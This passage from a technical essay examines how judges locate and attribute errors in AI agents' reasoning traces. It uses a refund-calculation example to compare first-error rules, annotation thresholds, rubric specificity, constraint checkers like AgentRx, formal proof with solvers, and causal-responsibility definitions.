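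The rule makes labelling simpler, but it discards every later error, including independent ones. In the refund run, it marks step 3, or step 2 if a malformed search counts as a mistake, and omits the forgotten deduction. A developer who relied on that label would remove the old policy, and the agent would then pay $12, still *r* too much. A judge that found the missing deduction but overlooked the outdated rate would get no credit.

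The benchmark also leaves out solutions on which experts couldn't agree. Zheng and colleagues had three people with doctoral-level expertise check each solution, added up to two more until three gave the same answer, and discarded the solution if no three did. This removed about 30% of solutions, even though the experts had the reference answers. In the hardest set, which has olympiad-level problems, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the retained solutions without errors but only 47.8% of those with errors. The errors left in the benchmark's solutions are therefore probably clearer than those models make in general.

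### Hard cases

With *r* = 4, the agent that uses the old rate and forgets the deduction reaches the correct payment by an invalid step. The step is an error because the same reasoning would give the wrong payment for almost any other value of *r*. Such cases are common on difficult problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for olympiad-level problems.

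In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered familiar logic puzzles so that remembered answers were no longer correct, then had annotators split each reasoning step into a premise and a conclusion and judge both. The paper calls a true conclusion from a flawed premise "fortuitous correctness" and a step with both parts wrong a "compounded failure".

This scheme can give the same step two different labels. The agent that correctly derives $4 from the 10% rate makes a valid inference from a false premise. The annotators' guidelines class this as a compounded failure, since both the rate and the amount are wrong. The judge model, however, is prompted to check whether the conclusion would follow if the premise were true. It would, so the model should report a wrong premise with a right conclusion, which the scheme classes as fortuitous correctness. The labels differ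 because "right" means true in the guidelines and valid in the prompt. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that their automated judge matched the human annotators 71% of the time, and this ambiguity may explain some of the mismatches.

Step 7 is awkward for a different reason when *r* is 4. The agent pays the right amount, but only because step 6 produced it by luck. Under Mukherjee and colleagues' rule, step 7 inherits an error because its premise is a faulty step. Since nothing about the payment is false, it is more accurate to say that the agent had no good reason to believe the amount was correct.

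Now suppose the agent writes at step 3, "This policy may be out of date, but I'll assume 10% for now." Wang and colleagues instruct judge models to flag only statements presented as definitive, not hypotheses or self-questioning. That seems right, since the agent said it was only assuming the rate. The calculation at step 6 can depend on the same assumption, but a payment can't be conditional. If the agent pays without confirming the rate, the error is at step 7, where it treats the assumed rate as confirmed.

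An agent may also correct its own mistake. It might write that the refund is $8, notice the missing deduction, and correct the figure before paying. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing measures give the wrong step a low score even when the model later corrects it, and a literal first-error rule would select that step too. By contrast, in *AudioProcessBench*, a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) instruct the annotating models to count a false claim as an error only if it appears in the final answer or a later step leading to that answer relies on it. Under this rule, neither the withdrawn figure nor the step that withdraws it is an error. For debugging, it would be better to record both the error and its correction. If the agent has already sent the $8, however, correcting the figure in its reasoning doesn't reverse the payment.

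When an agent never makes a check, the record has no entry for it, so a judge who must name the faulty step has no obvious choice. Zheng and colleagues count missing "necessary justifications" as errors, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues have a category for premises that are true but insufficient, but both leave annotators to decide how much is enough. The forgotten deduction is easy to place because the policy requires it and it belongs in step 6. No rule in the example requires the agent to look for a newer policy. If the retailer introduced such a rule, the error would most naturally belong in step 3, the first step to rely on the unchecked rate. Failing to check the rate is a separate complaint from using the wrong rate, because the agent would still have failed to check even if the 10% policy had turned out to be current.

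Finally, the agent might find the earlier refund by reading every order the customer has placed instead of searching by order number. This strategy is poor but permissible, and every statement the agent makes along the way may be true and well supported. Pisupati and colleagues had judges flag such inefficiency, which is useful to someone paying for the tokens. It needs a separate label, though, because the judge is comparing the step with a better one, not identifying anything false in it. If the task limited the number of searches, exceeding that limit would break a stated condition.

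### How annotation rules set thresholds

Definitions leave some steps in doubt, and the instructions for labeling those steps can change the results considerably. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told annotators who were uncertain to mark an error if the reasoning looked questionable or insufficiently justified. Zhao and colleagues told their annotating models to listen again before calling a claim about the audio wrong, and to prefer "correct" if they were still unsure. Suppose 70 of 100 steps are clearly sound, 10 are clearly wrong and 20 are doubtful. Marking every doubtful step as an error gives an error rate of 30%, while accepting them all gives 10%. Either policy can be sensible, but the two rates aren't comparable.

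Inherited errors need a threshold too. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the label "cascading error" only when a step's premise directly inherits a mistake from an earlier conclusion. Zhao and colleagues count a step as correct if it merely restates the mistake. If the step uses the mistake to reach a conclusion or rule out an answer, they mark it wrong and give it the original mistake's error type. If the refund agent repeated "the rate is 10%" in a summary, the sentence would therefore count as correct under their rule. Mukherjee and colleagues would mark it as an inherited error, provided they had already found the mistake at step 3.

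Requiring later steps to rely on a false claim goes further, because it makes the verdict on a step depend on its consequences. A misstated delivery date would count as an error only if the agent later used it, so a judge couldn't classify the misstatement until the run was over. This is a poor rule for training, though it may suit someone searching for causes of failure. The prompt attributes the requirement to ProcessBench, but ProcessBench's definition of an error contains no such general requirement.

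The threshold for marking an error also affects how often annotators agree. In *Phantom Recall*, each pair of the three annotators agreed on 89% to 93% of labels. An instruction to mark doubtful steps can raise agreement, because two annotators who doubt the same step will both mark it even if neither knows whether it is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues measured agreement on an error's location and type separately. Two models first labelled every step, and two members of the research team then independently reviewed 200 of the reasoning records on which the models had agreed completely. The reviewers agreed on more than 95% of error positions and more than 85% of error types. Records on which the models agreed were probably easier than average, so these figures are weak evidence of agreement on disputed ones. Neither study corrected for chance agreement, as kappa does. Chance produces more agreement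 on a yes-or-no question than on a choice among six types, so it may account for part of the gap between location and type.

The gap is nevertheless in the same direction as the one Pisupati and colleagues found. Zheng and colleagues didn't require their experts to name the type of error because they considered the categorisation intractable. Mukherjee and colleagues merged mathematical and logical errors when scoring because models often mistook one for the other.

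## How to write a criterion that leaves little to the judge

Judges often disagree about a step because the criterion doesn't cover some point, such as whether a repeated mistake counts again, and each judge has to decide alone. Whoever writes the criterion can settle many of these points in advance, but a good definition of the error isn't enough to do that.

### The parts of a specification

A full specification states when the criterion applies, what evidence the judge may use, what counts as a violation, what to do if evidence is missing, and how to rank several violations. The table gives these five parts for a criterion about step 3 of the refund run, where the agent took its rate from an outdated policy.

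| Part | Wording for step 3 | What the judge has to decide if the author omits it |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any step that takes a refund rate from a policy document | Whether later steps that use the rate count too |
| Evidence | The run, and the retailer's list of policy versions on the day of the run | Whether to look outside the run |
| Violation | The cited policy is not the latest version listed | How much checking the agent should have done |
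| Missing evidence | If there is no list, the verdict is "undetermined" | Whether to assume the best or the worst |
| Ranking | A breach of refund policy outranks a malformed tool call, and the earlier of two equal violations comes first | Which violation to report |

Without the first part, judges may differ on how many times to count one mistake. Steps 6 and 7 also depend on the 10% rate, so one judge could report a single violation and another could report three.

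The verdict on step 3 depends on the choice of evidence, because only the version list shows that the policy is outdated. If the evidence is too narrow, nobody can apply the criterion. *PolicyGuard* (2026) lists 43 requirements in the airline policy of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and finds that 29 cannot be checked from the contents of a tool call alone. Those 29 depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup, such as the requirement that the agent get the customer's confirmation before acting.

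If the version list is missing, a judge could accept step 3, reject it or decline to decide. "Undetermined" is usually the safest verdict because it shows the developer where evidence is lacking. But if a criterion requires an action, such as obtaining a confirmation before paying, and the complete record doesn't contain that action, the step is a violation because no evidence is missing.

Ranking matters when a judge must name a single step. Steps 2, 3 and 6 of the refund run each break a plausible criterion, but under the wording in the table, the judge names step 3. The judge should still record the other two so that the developer can fix them.

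### Five degrees of specification

An author can also word the violation itself more or less precisely. The next table shows five levels of precision for step 6, where the agent computed 10% of 80 without deducting the earlier refund.

| Degree | Criterion for step 6 | What the judge still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Open judgement | Is the reasoning at this step sound? | Nearly everything, including what "sound" means |
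| Rubric item | The agent applies the refund policy fully (2), partly (1) or not at all (0) | Whether a correct multiplication without the deduction earns a 1 |
| Checklist item with quoted evidence | Does the calculation subtract the earlier refund? Answer yes or no, and quote both the calculation and the earlier refund | Whether the quotations support the answer |
| Executable test | The rate from step 3 times the price from step 4, minus the earlier refund from step 5, equals the amount at step 6 | Nothing, provided that a program can read the four numbers |
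| Formal proof | The amount at step 6 follows logically from the policy the agent read and the figures in steps 4 and 5 | Nothing, provided that somebody has translated the policy and figures correctly |

A rubric is a list of criteria with a description of what earns each score. Quotations make a checklist answer easier to audit because a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the record, although it can't confirm that they justify the answer. With *r* = 1, the executable test computes 0.10 × 80 − 1 = 7, compares this with the agent's 8 and reports a violation. The test uses the agent's own rate so that it checks only the calculation, while the criterion for step 3 covers the outdated policy.

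How many criteria can become executable tests depends on the task. A program can check a booking by comparing structured data, but mostly has no such data for judging the quality of a summary. *PROBE* (2026) defines 20 policies for a flight-booking agent and turns 16 into deterministic checks on tool calls, replies and the database. The other four, including the rules on obtaining explicit confirmation and not disclosing internal prices, initially needed a judge model. *MANTRA* (2026) generates compliance tests from procedural manuals and grades agents on them deterministically, with 285 test cases across six domains. By contrast, in *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) offered a model four simple programs, such as a detector of repeated phrases, for checking 75 criteria about summaries, medical conversations and chat. The model found no criterion that any of the four could check.

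A tight criterion can make a subtle error as easy to detect as a failed search. The agent's statement at step 3 looks right because the document it quotes is genuine. But if the criterion is "the cited policy is the latest version listed", a program can compare the document's version number with the list and report a mismatch. This check requires no knowledge of refunds and no suspicion that anything is wrong. However, somebody has to realise beforehand that policies go out of date and keep a list of them.

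This approach works less well for other matters, such as ambiguity. Suppose the customer writes, "Please refund the late delivery." The customer could want the compensation due on a late order or a refund of the delivery charge. The retailer could require the agent to ask whenever a request has two reasonable readings, but a judge would then have to decide which readings are reasonable. A list of ambiguous phrases would be easy to apply but would miss most ambiguous requests. Even specialists disagree about which sentences are ambiguous. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) defines a sentence as ambiguous if several non-equivalent translations into logic are defensible. Its two reviewers, both trained in logic, disagreed in 10.2% of cases in one dataset and 13% in the other.

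### Do finer rubrics make judge models better?

Han and Kim tested separately whether a more detailed rubric makes judge models more consistent with one another and whether it makes them more accurate. Five judge models from three companies scored texts, and an editor model then rewrote the rubric clauses on which they had disagreed most, without seeing human ratings. On news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles more than two judges. Rewriting the same number of other clauses barely changed agreement, so the gain came from clarifying the disputed clauses.

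Agreement with expert ratings didn't improve. The estimated change was −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021) on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On the medical and chat datasets, Han and Kim found no change that met their criteria in either kind of agreement. The judges of the summaries apparently converged on a shared reading of each clause, but nothing in the procedure steered them toward the experts' reading. The evidence is unusually good because Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses in advance and used recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

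Breaking a broad question into narrow ones can make a model judge agree less with people. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly models and people ranked texts. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When GPT-4o gave each response to an instruction one overall score, tau was 0.536. It fell to 0.464 when GPT-4o answered several yes-or-no questions in separate calls, and to 0.167 when it answered them all in one call. In the single call, GPT-4o tended to say yes to everything.

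Examples and context helped more. When Huynh and colleagues added them and asked about each criterion separately, tau for word choice rose from 0.439 to 0.554 on one set of essays. The benefit varied with the model and task, and both judge models they used are now old.

The number of possible scores also matters. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between judges and people, measured by macro F1, was about 20 percentage points higher when judges marked each criterion as met or unmet than when they could also give partial credit. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. If the answers are evenly spread, random guessing scores about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three, so much of the gain may come from having fewer options. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judge models matched the human majority in 78–84% of cases on whether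 a research plan met its stated requirements, but in only 50–66% on whether its execution was clear.

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that converts a rubric into a fixed checklist, reuses it unchanged for every text, checks the evidence that the judge cites, and adjusts the scores to the scale that human raters use. They measured agreement with human raters on essays using a form of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Agreement was 0.458 when GPT-4o-mini scored the essays directly, 0.541 when those scores were adjusted to the human scale, and 0.708 with the full system. The checklist and evidence together therefore seem to improve agreement more than the adjustment alone. Their separate contributions are less clear, because removing either one lowered agreement by less than the reported standard error. Hong and colleagues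 also warn that a checklist made from a vague rubric may remain vague.

These studies all use human ratings of essays, summaries or answers as their standard. A judge checking step 6 can redo the sum instead, so a narrow question may improve accuracy more there than it does for essays. The gain would come from having something to check the answer against, which rewording the question can't provide.

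### AgentRx: generated tests and a judge that can overrule them

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) apply generated criteria to agents' runs. Their system, AgentRx, searches a failed run in five stages for the critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent does not recover.

1. A language model writes constraints, which are conditions that the run should satisfy. It derives global constraints from the descriptions of the tools and, where there is one, the company's policy. At each step it also writes constraints specific to that run, based on the task and what has happened so far.
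2. Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether it applies to a given step. For example, a guard may select only steps that call a payment tool. If the guard isn't met, AgentRx skips the constraint.
3. If the guard is met, AgentRx evaluates the constraint and returns "satisfied" or "violated" with supporting evidence. It runs code for some constraints and asks a language model about others.
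4. AgentRx adds every violation to a validation log. Each entry has the form (*k*, *C*, *e*), where *k* is the step number, *C* the constraint and *e* the evidence.
5. A judge model reads the task, the run, the log and a checklist of nine kinds of failure. It then names the critical step and the kind of failure. The judge may disregard a violation if the rest of the run suggests that it is harmless or mistaken.

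In one τ-bench run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. The number was plausible but wrong, and finding the error required a recount. AgentRx generated code that counted the available options in the preceding tool result and compared the total with the agent's number. The two differed, so AgentRx logged a violation at that step.

The guards, the code and the log follow fixed rules once they exist. But a language model still uses judgment to write the constraints, evaluate those without code, and choose the critical step. The T-shirt code shows how much can depend on how a check is written. It looks for a number directly before the word "available" and otherwise takes the first number in the message. If an agent correctly wrote, "Of the 12 T-shirts, 10 are in stock," the code would extract 12, compare it with 10 and report a violation.

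AgentRx also treats missing evidence inconsistently. The written description of the T-shirt constraint counts a number with no supporting tool result as a violation, but the code stops with an error message instead. Another constraint, evaluated by a language model, requires the customer to confirm before the agent changes an order. Under its instructions, the model must discard unclear points and pass the step if evidence is missing. This constraint should catch missing confirmations, so a model could follow the instructions and still pass a violation.

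Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs. The runs came from τ-bench's retail tasks, Flash (a system that investigates faults in cloud services), Magentic-One (a team of agents for web and file tasks), and a mixture of nine other task domains. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.89. That is high, but Barke and colleagues present it mainly as evidence that the categories are clear, and they don't separate agreement on the step from agreement on the category.

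GPT-5 judged the runs in four setups. In the first it had only the run and the category definitions, and in the others it also had the log, the checklist or both. The table shows how often it named the annotated step in each setup.

| Source of runs | Number of runs | Judge alone | With log | With checklist | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 39.3% |
| Flash | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% | 82.5% | 80.2% |
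| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Other domains | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 55.6% | 61.5% |

The log helped most on τ-bench, where the judge got about five more steps right out of 39, and in the mixed domains, where it got about four more right out of 45. The log made little difference on Flash and Magentic-One. When o3, an older OpenAI model, was the judge, the log alone lowered accuracy on τ-bench from 29.1% to 27.4%, but the log and checklist together raised it to 34.2%.

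Barke and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 75% over an adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' earlier method, which scored 18.8% on τ-bench. The 75% figure appears to use the best version of AgentRx for each source of runs, and on Flash that version had the checklist but no log. Comparing AgentRx with the same judge working alone therefore better shows what the generated constraints add.

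The results by type of failure fit the distinction between checkable errors and ambiguous requests. On τ-bench, adding the log to the checklist raised the share of misread tool results that the judge classified correctly from 67% to 100%. The most common failures, at a third of the runs, were those in which the user had given too little information. The judge classified none of these correctly, with or without the log.

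A real violation can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, an agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps around that assumption. AgentRx's judge blamed a content filter that blocked the run much later, at step 51, because the log contained clear evidence of the block.

### Formal proof and the problem of translation

A formal proof is the tightest way to check a reasoning step. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, translate statements into first-order logic, a language with exact symbols for words such as "all", "some" and "not". They then use Z3, a program called a solver that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. If *S* is the set of premises and *c* the conclusion, then

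*S* entails *c* exactly when *S* and "not *c*" cannot both be true.

For step 6 with *r* = 1, the premises are that the rate is 0.10, the price is 80, the earlier refund is 1, and the amount due is the rate times the price, minus the earlier refund. The conclusion is that the amount due is 8. A solver would look for a case in which the premises hold and the amount isn't 8, find one in which it is 7, and reject the step.

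The premises need checking too. If someone includes both policies from the server, the rate has to be both 0.10 and 0.15. No case satisfies both premises, so the solver can't find a counterexample to any conclusion and would accept $8 or any other amount. Ansari and Liza therefore test separately whether the premises contradict one another. Consistent premises can still be false, as the agent's 10% rate is.

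Researchers have applied such methods to models' reasoning as well as to people's. Ansari and Liza describe three such projects. Pei and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning texts with Z3 and found errors in the reference annotations. Feng and colleagues (2026) verify the individual steps of models' reasoning, and Huang and colleagues (2026) check models' explanations with Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every inference of a proof.

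Much of the difficulty in Ansari and Liza's study lay outside the solver. They wanted to check human-written reasoning about problems from FOLIO, a dataset of short stories and conclusions in English with translations into logic. Of the problems with a definite answer and a human-written solution, 763 had translations that a program could read. In 354 of these (46%), the translated premises didn't entail what the dataset's label required. Simple tests linked 208 of the failures to recognisable faults, such as two names for the same thing, and left the other 146 unexplained. The dataset can pair one story with several conclusions, so a single faulty premise may account for more than one failure.

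After further exclusions, Ansari and Liza checked the solutions to 386 problems. o3-mini translated each step, and Z3 tested whether the step followed from the premises its human author had cited. Z3 rejected 230 of the 1,305 steps. But 191 of those did follow from the full set of premises, so the author had usually cited too few. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 by hand and attributed 21 to faulty human reasoning, 11 to o3-mini's translation and 7 to the dataset's annotations. Faulty human reasoning therefore accounted for only 9% of the 230 rejections.

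Those 21 errors can be easy for a reader to miss. In one, the premise says that a song is not both from the 12th century and classical music that Max listens to. The author concluded that it is neither, although the premise rules out only the combination. The solver detects this mistake immediately if the translation is correct.

An accepted step can also rest on a bad translation. Ansari and Liza reviewed 50 accepted steps and judged 46 of the translations faithful (92%, with a 95% interval from 81% to 97%). The steps were single sentences, and the translator could reuse the vocabulary of the existing formulas.

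Brunello and colleagues reviewed the translations in 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, a dataset of English sentences and matching formulas, both generated by GPT-4. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% and 42% of the entries, respectively. Most of these were grammatically valid but had the wrong meaning, so a program that checks only grammar would accept them. The two reviewers initially disagreed about the correctness of 9.1% of the FOLIO formulas and 7% of the MALLS formulas, so the exact rates are uncertain, but errors are plainly common.

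Errors in the references distort the scores of the systems under test. After Brunello and colleagues corrected the references, the measured accuracy of three models at translating FOLIO rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. The models also received a corrected vocabulary, which probably accounts for part of the increase.

The refund policy presents the same danger. It sets the refund at "15% of the price minus any earlier refund". The retailer means 0.15 × 80 − *r*, but a translator could read it as 0.15 × (80 − *r*). With *r* = 4, the retailer owes $8, but a solver given the second formula would prove that it owes $11.40. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' plans against formal versions of real customer-service policies. While auditing the results, its developers had to correct rules they had encoded wrongly and add others they had left out.

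Careful preparation can reduce the problem. Brunello and colleagues found no wrong formulas among 213 entries from a collection of instructor-validated logic exercises. For less reliable datasets, they had a model propose corrections and direct human reviewers to the entries most likely to be wrong. They estimate that this method could bring FOLIO to 90% accuracy after people had reviewed about a fifth of it. A retailer that uses one policy for thousands of refunds could reasonably check the whole translation by hand.

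### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice. In his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow contrasts a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. The speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers decide what it forbids before anyone drives. The other ban is a standard, which leaves a court to decide afterwards what speed was excessive. Rules generally cost more to write and less to apply, and drivers can more easily predict how a court will treat them. Kaplow concludes that rules make most sense for situations that arise often, because the cost of writing them is spread over many cases.

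For the same reason, it makes sense to use an executable test for refunds but open judgement for a research task that an agent will attempt only once. Barke and colleagues put the cost of a judge working alone at $0.05 per run and that of the cheaper version of AgentRx at $0.18, about 81% of which goes on writing constraints. A company with a stable policy could write its global constraints once and reuse them, spreading their cost over many runs.

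The usual objection to rules is that they give the wrong result in cases the people who wrote them didn't foresee. Suppose the retailer adds next month's refund policy to its list a week early. If the criterion is that the cited policy must be the latest version listed, an agent that correctly uses today's policy fails, while one that uses next month's passes. A judge with the looser instruction to check whether the agent "used the policy that applied" would probably get both cases right.

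Kaplow considers the objection partly misleading because people who make it tend to compare a simple rule with a sophisticated standard. A more detailed rule can fit better. In this example, the author could change "the latest version listed" to "the latest version in force on the day of the refund". Even that would fail if the retailer had promised customers the terms in force when they ordered. Each amendment covers one more case, and the author can only write it after thinking of that case.

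AgentRx lets the judge overrule the log, which protects against bad constraints but also restores the discretion that the constraints removed. A developer can limit that discretion by requiring the judge to name any constraint it sets aside and the fact that makes it inapplicable. If the same exception keeps arising, the developer can write it into the constraint and apply the new version to old runs too, so that error rates remain comparable.

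## What it means for one step to have caused the failure

Anyone with the current policy and a calculator can confirm that steps 3 and 6 of the refund run are wrong, but that doesn't show which of them made the agent pay the wrong amount. The natural test is to ask whether the run would still have failed if the agent had got one of those steps right. But whoever applies the test has to decide what the agent does in the rest of the imagined run, and that decision can change which step they blame.

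### The decisive error

Zhang and colleagues use this test to define the labels in Who&When, their dataset of 184 failed runs. For a run τ, let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake is a pair (*i*, *t*), which means that agent *i* took a wrong action at step *t*. Correcting that mistake gives a new run, τ[*i*, *t*]. The steps before *t* stay as they were, and a correct action replaces the wrong one at *t*. The actions after *t* also change, "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". The mistake is a decisive error if the correction turns the failure into a success:

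Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ[*i*, *t*]) = 0, and Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0 otherwise.

A run may contain several decisive errors, which together form the set

*C*(τ) = {(*i*, *t*) : Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1}.

The label is the pair in *C*(τ) with the smallest *t*. Taking the earliest is a convention that gives every run a single label.

A step can be decisive only if it is a mistake. Without that restriction, the last action before the outcome would nearly always qualify. In the refund run, correcting the $8 payment at step 7 would repair the result, but step 7 only passes on the amount from step 6. Step 7 is therefore an inherited error, and the correction belongs at an earlier step.

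### Two refund runs

The definition is easiest to test on two versions of the refund run that differ only in *r*, the earlier refund. In both, the agent uses the old 10% rate at step 3, omits the deduction at step 6, and pays $8.

| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount due | $12 | $10 |
| Payment with only step 3 corrected | $12 (success) | $12 (failure) |
| Payment with only step 6 corrected | $8 (failure) | $6 (failure) |
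| Payment with both corrected | $12 (success) | $10 (success) |

Correcting step 6 here means subtracting the earlier refund from the agent's own figure. Writing $10 at step 6 would also correct the rate, which the agent got wrong at a different step.

When *r* is 0, there is nothing to deduct, so forgetting the deduction doesn't change the result. Correcting step 3 repairs the run and correcting step 6 doesn't, so step 3 is the obvious cause.

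When *r* is 2, neither correction alone prevents the failure. Suppose the later steps change only as much as the correction requires, so an agent with the right rate still forgets the deduction. Then *C*(τ) is empty, and a run that failed because of two plain mistakes has no decisive error. The clause about later actions avoids this. If someone corrects step 3 and also fixes the later steps, the agent deducts the $2 and pays $10, so step 3 is decisive.

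However, the clause can make a harmless error count as decisive. The search at step 2 was malformed, but the agent immediately repeated it and no harm resulted. If someone corrects that search and every later step, including steps 3 and 6, the agent again pays $10. The formula therefore counts step 2 as a decisive error, and because step 2 comes before step 3, it becomes the label.

The same thing happens in most runs. Suppose the task was possible at the start and only the agent's own mistakes could make it impossible. Correcting the first mistake and everything after it leaves a run with no mistakes, which succeeds. The first mistake is then always the earliest decisive one, so the definition picks out the same step as the first-error rule Zheng and colleagues used for mathematical solutions. Zhang and colleagues can't have intended this, since they say only some of the mistakes in a run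 lead to failure.

A second test would exclude harmless mistakes by correcting all but one mistake and checking whether the run still fails. With *r* = 2, the run succeeds if the only mistake is the malformed search in step 2. It fails if the only mistake is the old rate in step 3, because the agent pays $6, or the missing deduction in step 6, because the agent pays $12. The test therefore excludes only step 2. With *r* = 0, it also excludes step 6.

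The cause also depends on what counts as the failure. With *r* = 2, the customer receives $2 too little. If the failure is that the payment isn't exactly $10, no single correction prevents it. But if the failure is that the customer was underpaid, correcting step 3 alone is enough, because the customer then gets $12. Correcting step 6 alone increases the shortfall to $4, because the missing deduction had offset part of it. A benchmark's outcome check defines the failure, but a customer's complaint may not make clear which one is meant.

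### Errors that contribute to a failure

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, do not require that one correction rescue the run. They look for every failure-contributing step, which has to meet two conditions:

1. The action is erroneous given the task and the earlier steps, meaning that it contains a hallucination (an invented claim), makes an erroneous tool call or fails to handle a tool error.
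2. The agent doesn't correct the error later, and the error contributes to the failure.

They give two reasons for the change. Failures in complex tasks often come from several compounding errors. Annotators who have only the record also can't check what would have happened, because they have no ideal replacement action and can't regenerate the rest of the run.

This definition works better for part of the refund run. It excludes step 2, which the agent corrected, and it allows both step 3 and step 6 to be labeled when *r* is 2. A developer who saw both labels would know to fix both steps.

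But the definition leaves open what "contributes" means, which is the hard part of the question. With *r* = 2, the missing deduction moved the payment closer to the right amount, so one annotator could reasonably say it didn't contribute to the failure. Another could point out that this mistake alone would have made the run fail.

The list of errors also fits subtle mistakes poorly. When the agent forgot the deduction, it neither made a tool call nor invented anything. At step 3, nothing in the task or the earlier steps showed that the policy was outdated, so the agent's choice may not have been an error given what it knew. An annotator could therefore follow the definition and leave out both steps that matter.

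### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Philosophers and computer scientists studied this problem long before anyone applied their work to agents. In a standard example, lightning and a dropped match each start a fire that alone would have burnt down the forest. The forest would still have burnt without the lightning, and likewise without the match, so neither counts as a cause under the simple test. The refund run with *r* = 2 has the same structure, because either mistake alone would have produced a wrong payment.

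The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that covers such cases. It starts with a model that states how each variable depends on the others. For the refund run, the model is

payment = rate × 80 − deduction,

and the run fails if the payment differs from 12 − *r*. Roughly, in the version they published in 2005, a mistake is a cause if the failure depends on it under some suitable change to the other variables. The mistake must also still produce the failure once that change is in place.

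With *r* = 2, if the agent had made the deduction, it would have paid $6 with the old rate and $10 with the current one, so the failure depends on the rate and step 3 is a cause. If the agent had instead used the current rate, it would have paid $12 without the deduction and $10 with it, so step 6 is also a cause.

Halpern later proposed a stricter version, in which the other variables can be held fixed only at the values they actually had. Under that version, neither mistake is a cause by itself, but the two together are. The two versions differ in whether the word "cause" applies to each mistake or to the pair, but not in what each correction would do.

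In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of how responsible each cause is. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a given cause, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1).

Their example is an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1.

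With *r* = 0, step 3 has a degree of 1 and step 6 has a degree of 0. With *r* = 2, each has a degree of 1/2, because one other correction is needed before the outcome depends on that step. The degrees needn't add up to 1, so they aren't shares of the blame. For example, suppose a supervisor must approve each payment and approves a wrong one by mistake. If the agent and the supervisor could each have prevented the failure by acting correctly, both have a degree of 1.

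This approach describes the *r* = 2 run more fully than a single label can, and it doesn't need to assume that everything after the correction goes well. But it needs the model first. For the refund, the model is arithmetic. When an agent researches a question on the web, nobody knows what it would have found with another search. The agent's choices are also partly random, so the same correction might fix one attempt and not another.

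### Rules for choosing one step

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single label for each run and includes rules for awkward cases. Its 1,140 failed runs average 156 steps and cover tasks such as planning trips, repairing code and using websites. The label marks the root step, which is the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error, provided that the error is relevant to the failure and the agent hasn't repaired it by the end of the run. Later steps that only carry out, pass on or reveal the error don't qualify.

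The rules also cover handoffs, in which one agent instructs another. If the instruction contains the error and the recipient follows it, the instruction is the root. The recipient's step can be the root only if it departs from the instruction or adds a new error.

In the refund run with *r* = 2, the rules exclude step 2, because the agent repaired it, and step 7, because it passes on an earlier mistake. Step 3 is then the natural root. The judge still has to interpret "decisive" and "relevant", but has fewer choices than with the formula alone.

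One of the travel-planning runs shows why such choices matter. In steps 73 to 77, an agent recorded several places to stay and treated their nightly prices as totals for two nights. Later agents checked the plan and corrected a different sum, but kept the wrong lodging total. The reference label is step 73, where the misreading first appears, but the entry for the property the agents eventually chose is at step 74. Correcting only the step 73 entry would presumably have left the final plan wrong. The label makes sense if the correction is to the agent's understanding of the prices, which affects all five entries.

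Other datasets define their labels differently. According to the comparison by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, the labels in the TraceElephant dataset mark the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Another, *Failure as a Process*, separately marks the decisive error, the point after which agents in practice no longer recover, and the first observable sign of trouble. The refund run with *r* = 2 shows how much the labeled step can depend on the definition.

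| Question | Answer when *r* = 2 |
|---|---|
| Which single correction repairs the run if the agent repeats its other mistakes? | None |
| What is the earliest mistake whose correction repairs the run if all later steps are right? | Step 2, or step 3 if a malformed search doesn't count as a mistake |
| What is the smallest set of mistakes whose correction repairs the run? | Steps 3 and 6 |
| What is the earliest relevant error that the agent never repaired? | Step 3 |
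| When did failure become inevitable? | Step 7, if the agent can't amend a payment |

Two judges who name different steps as "the cause" may therefore agree on every fact about the run.

### What the Who&When annotators did

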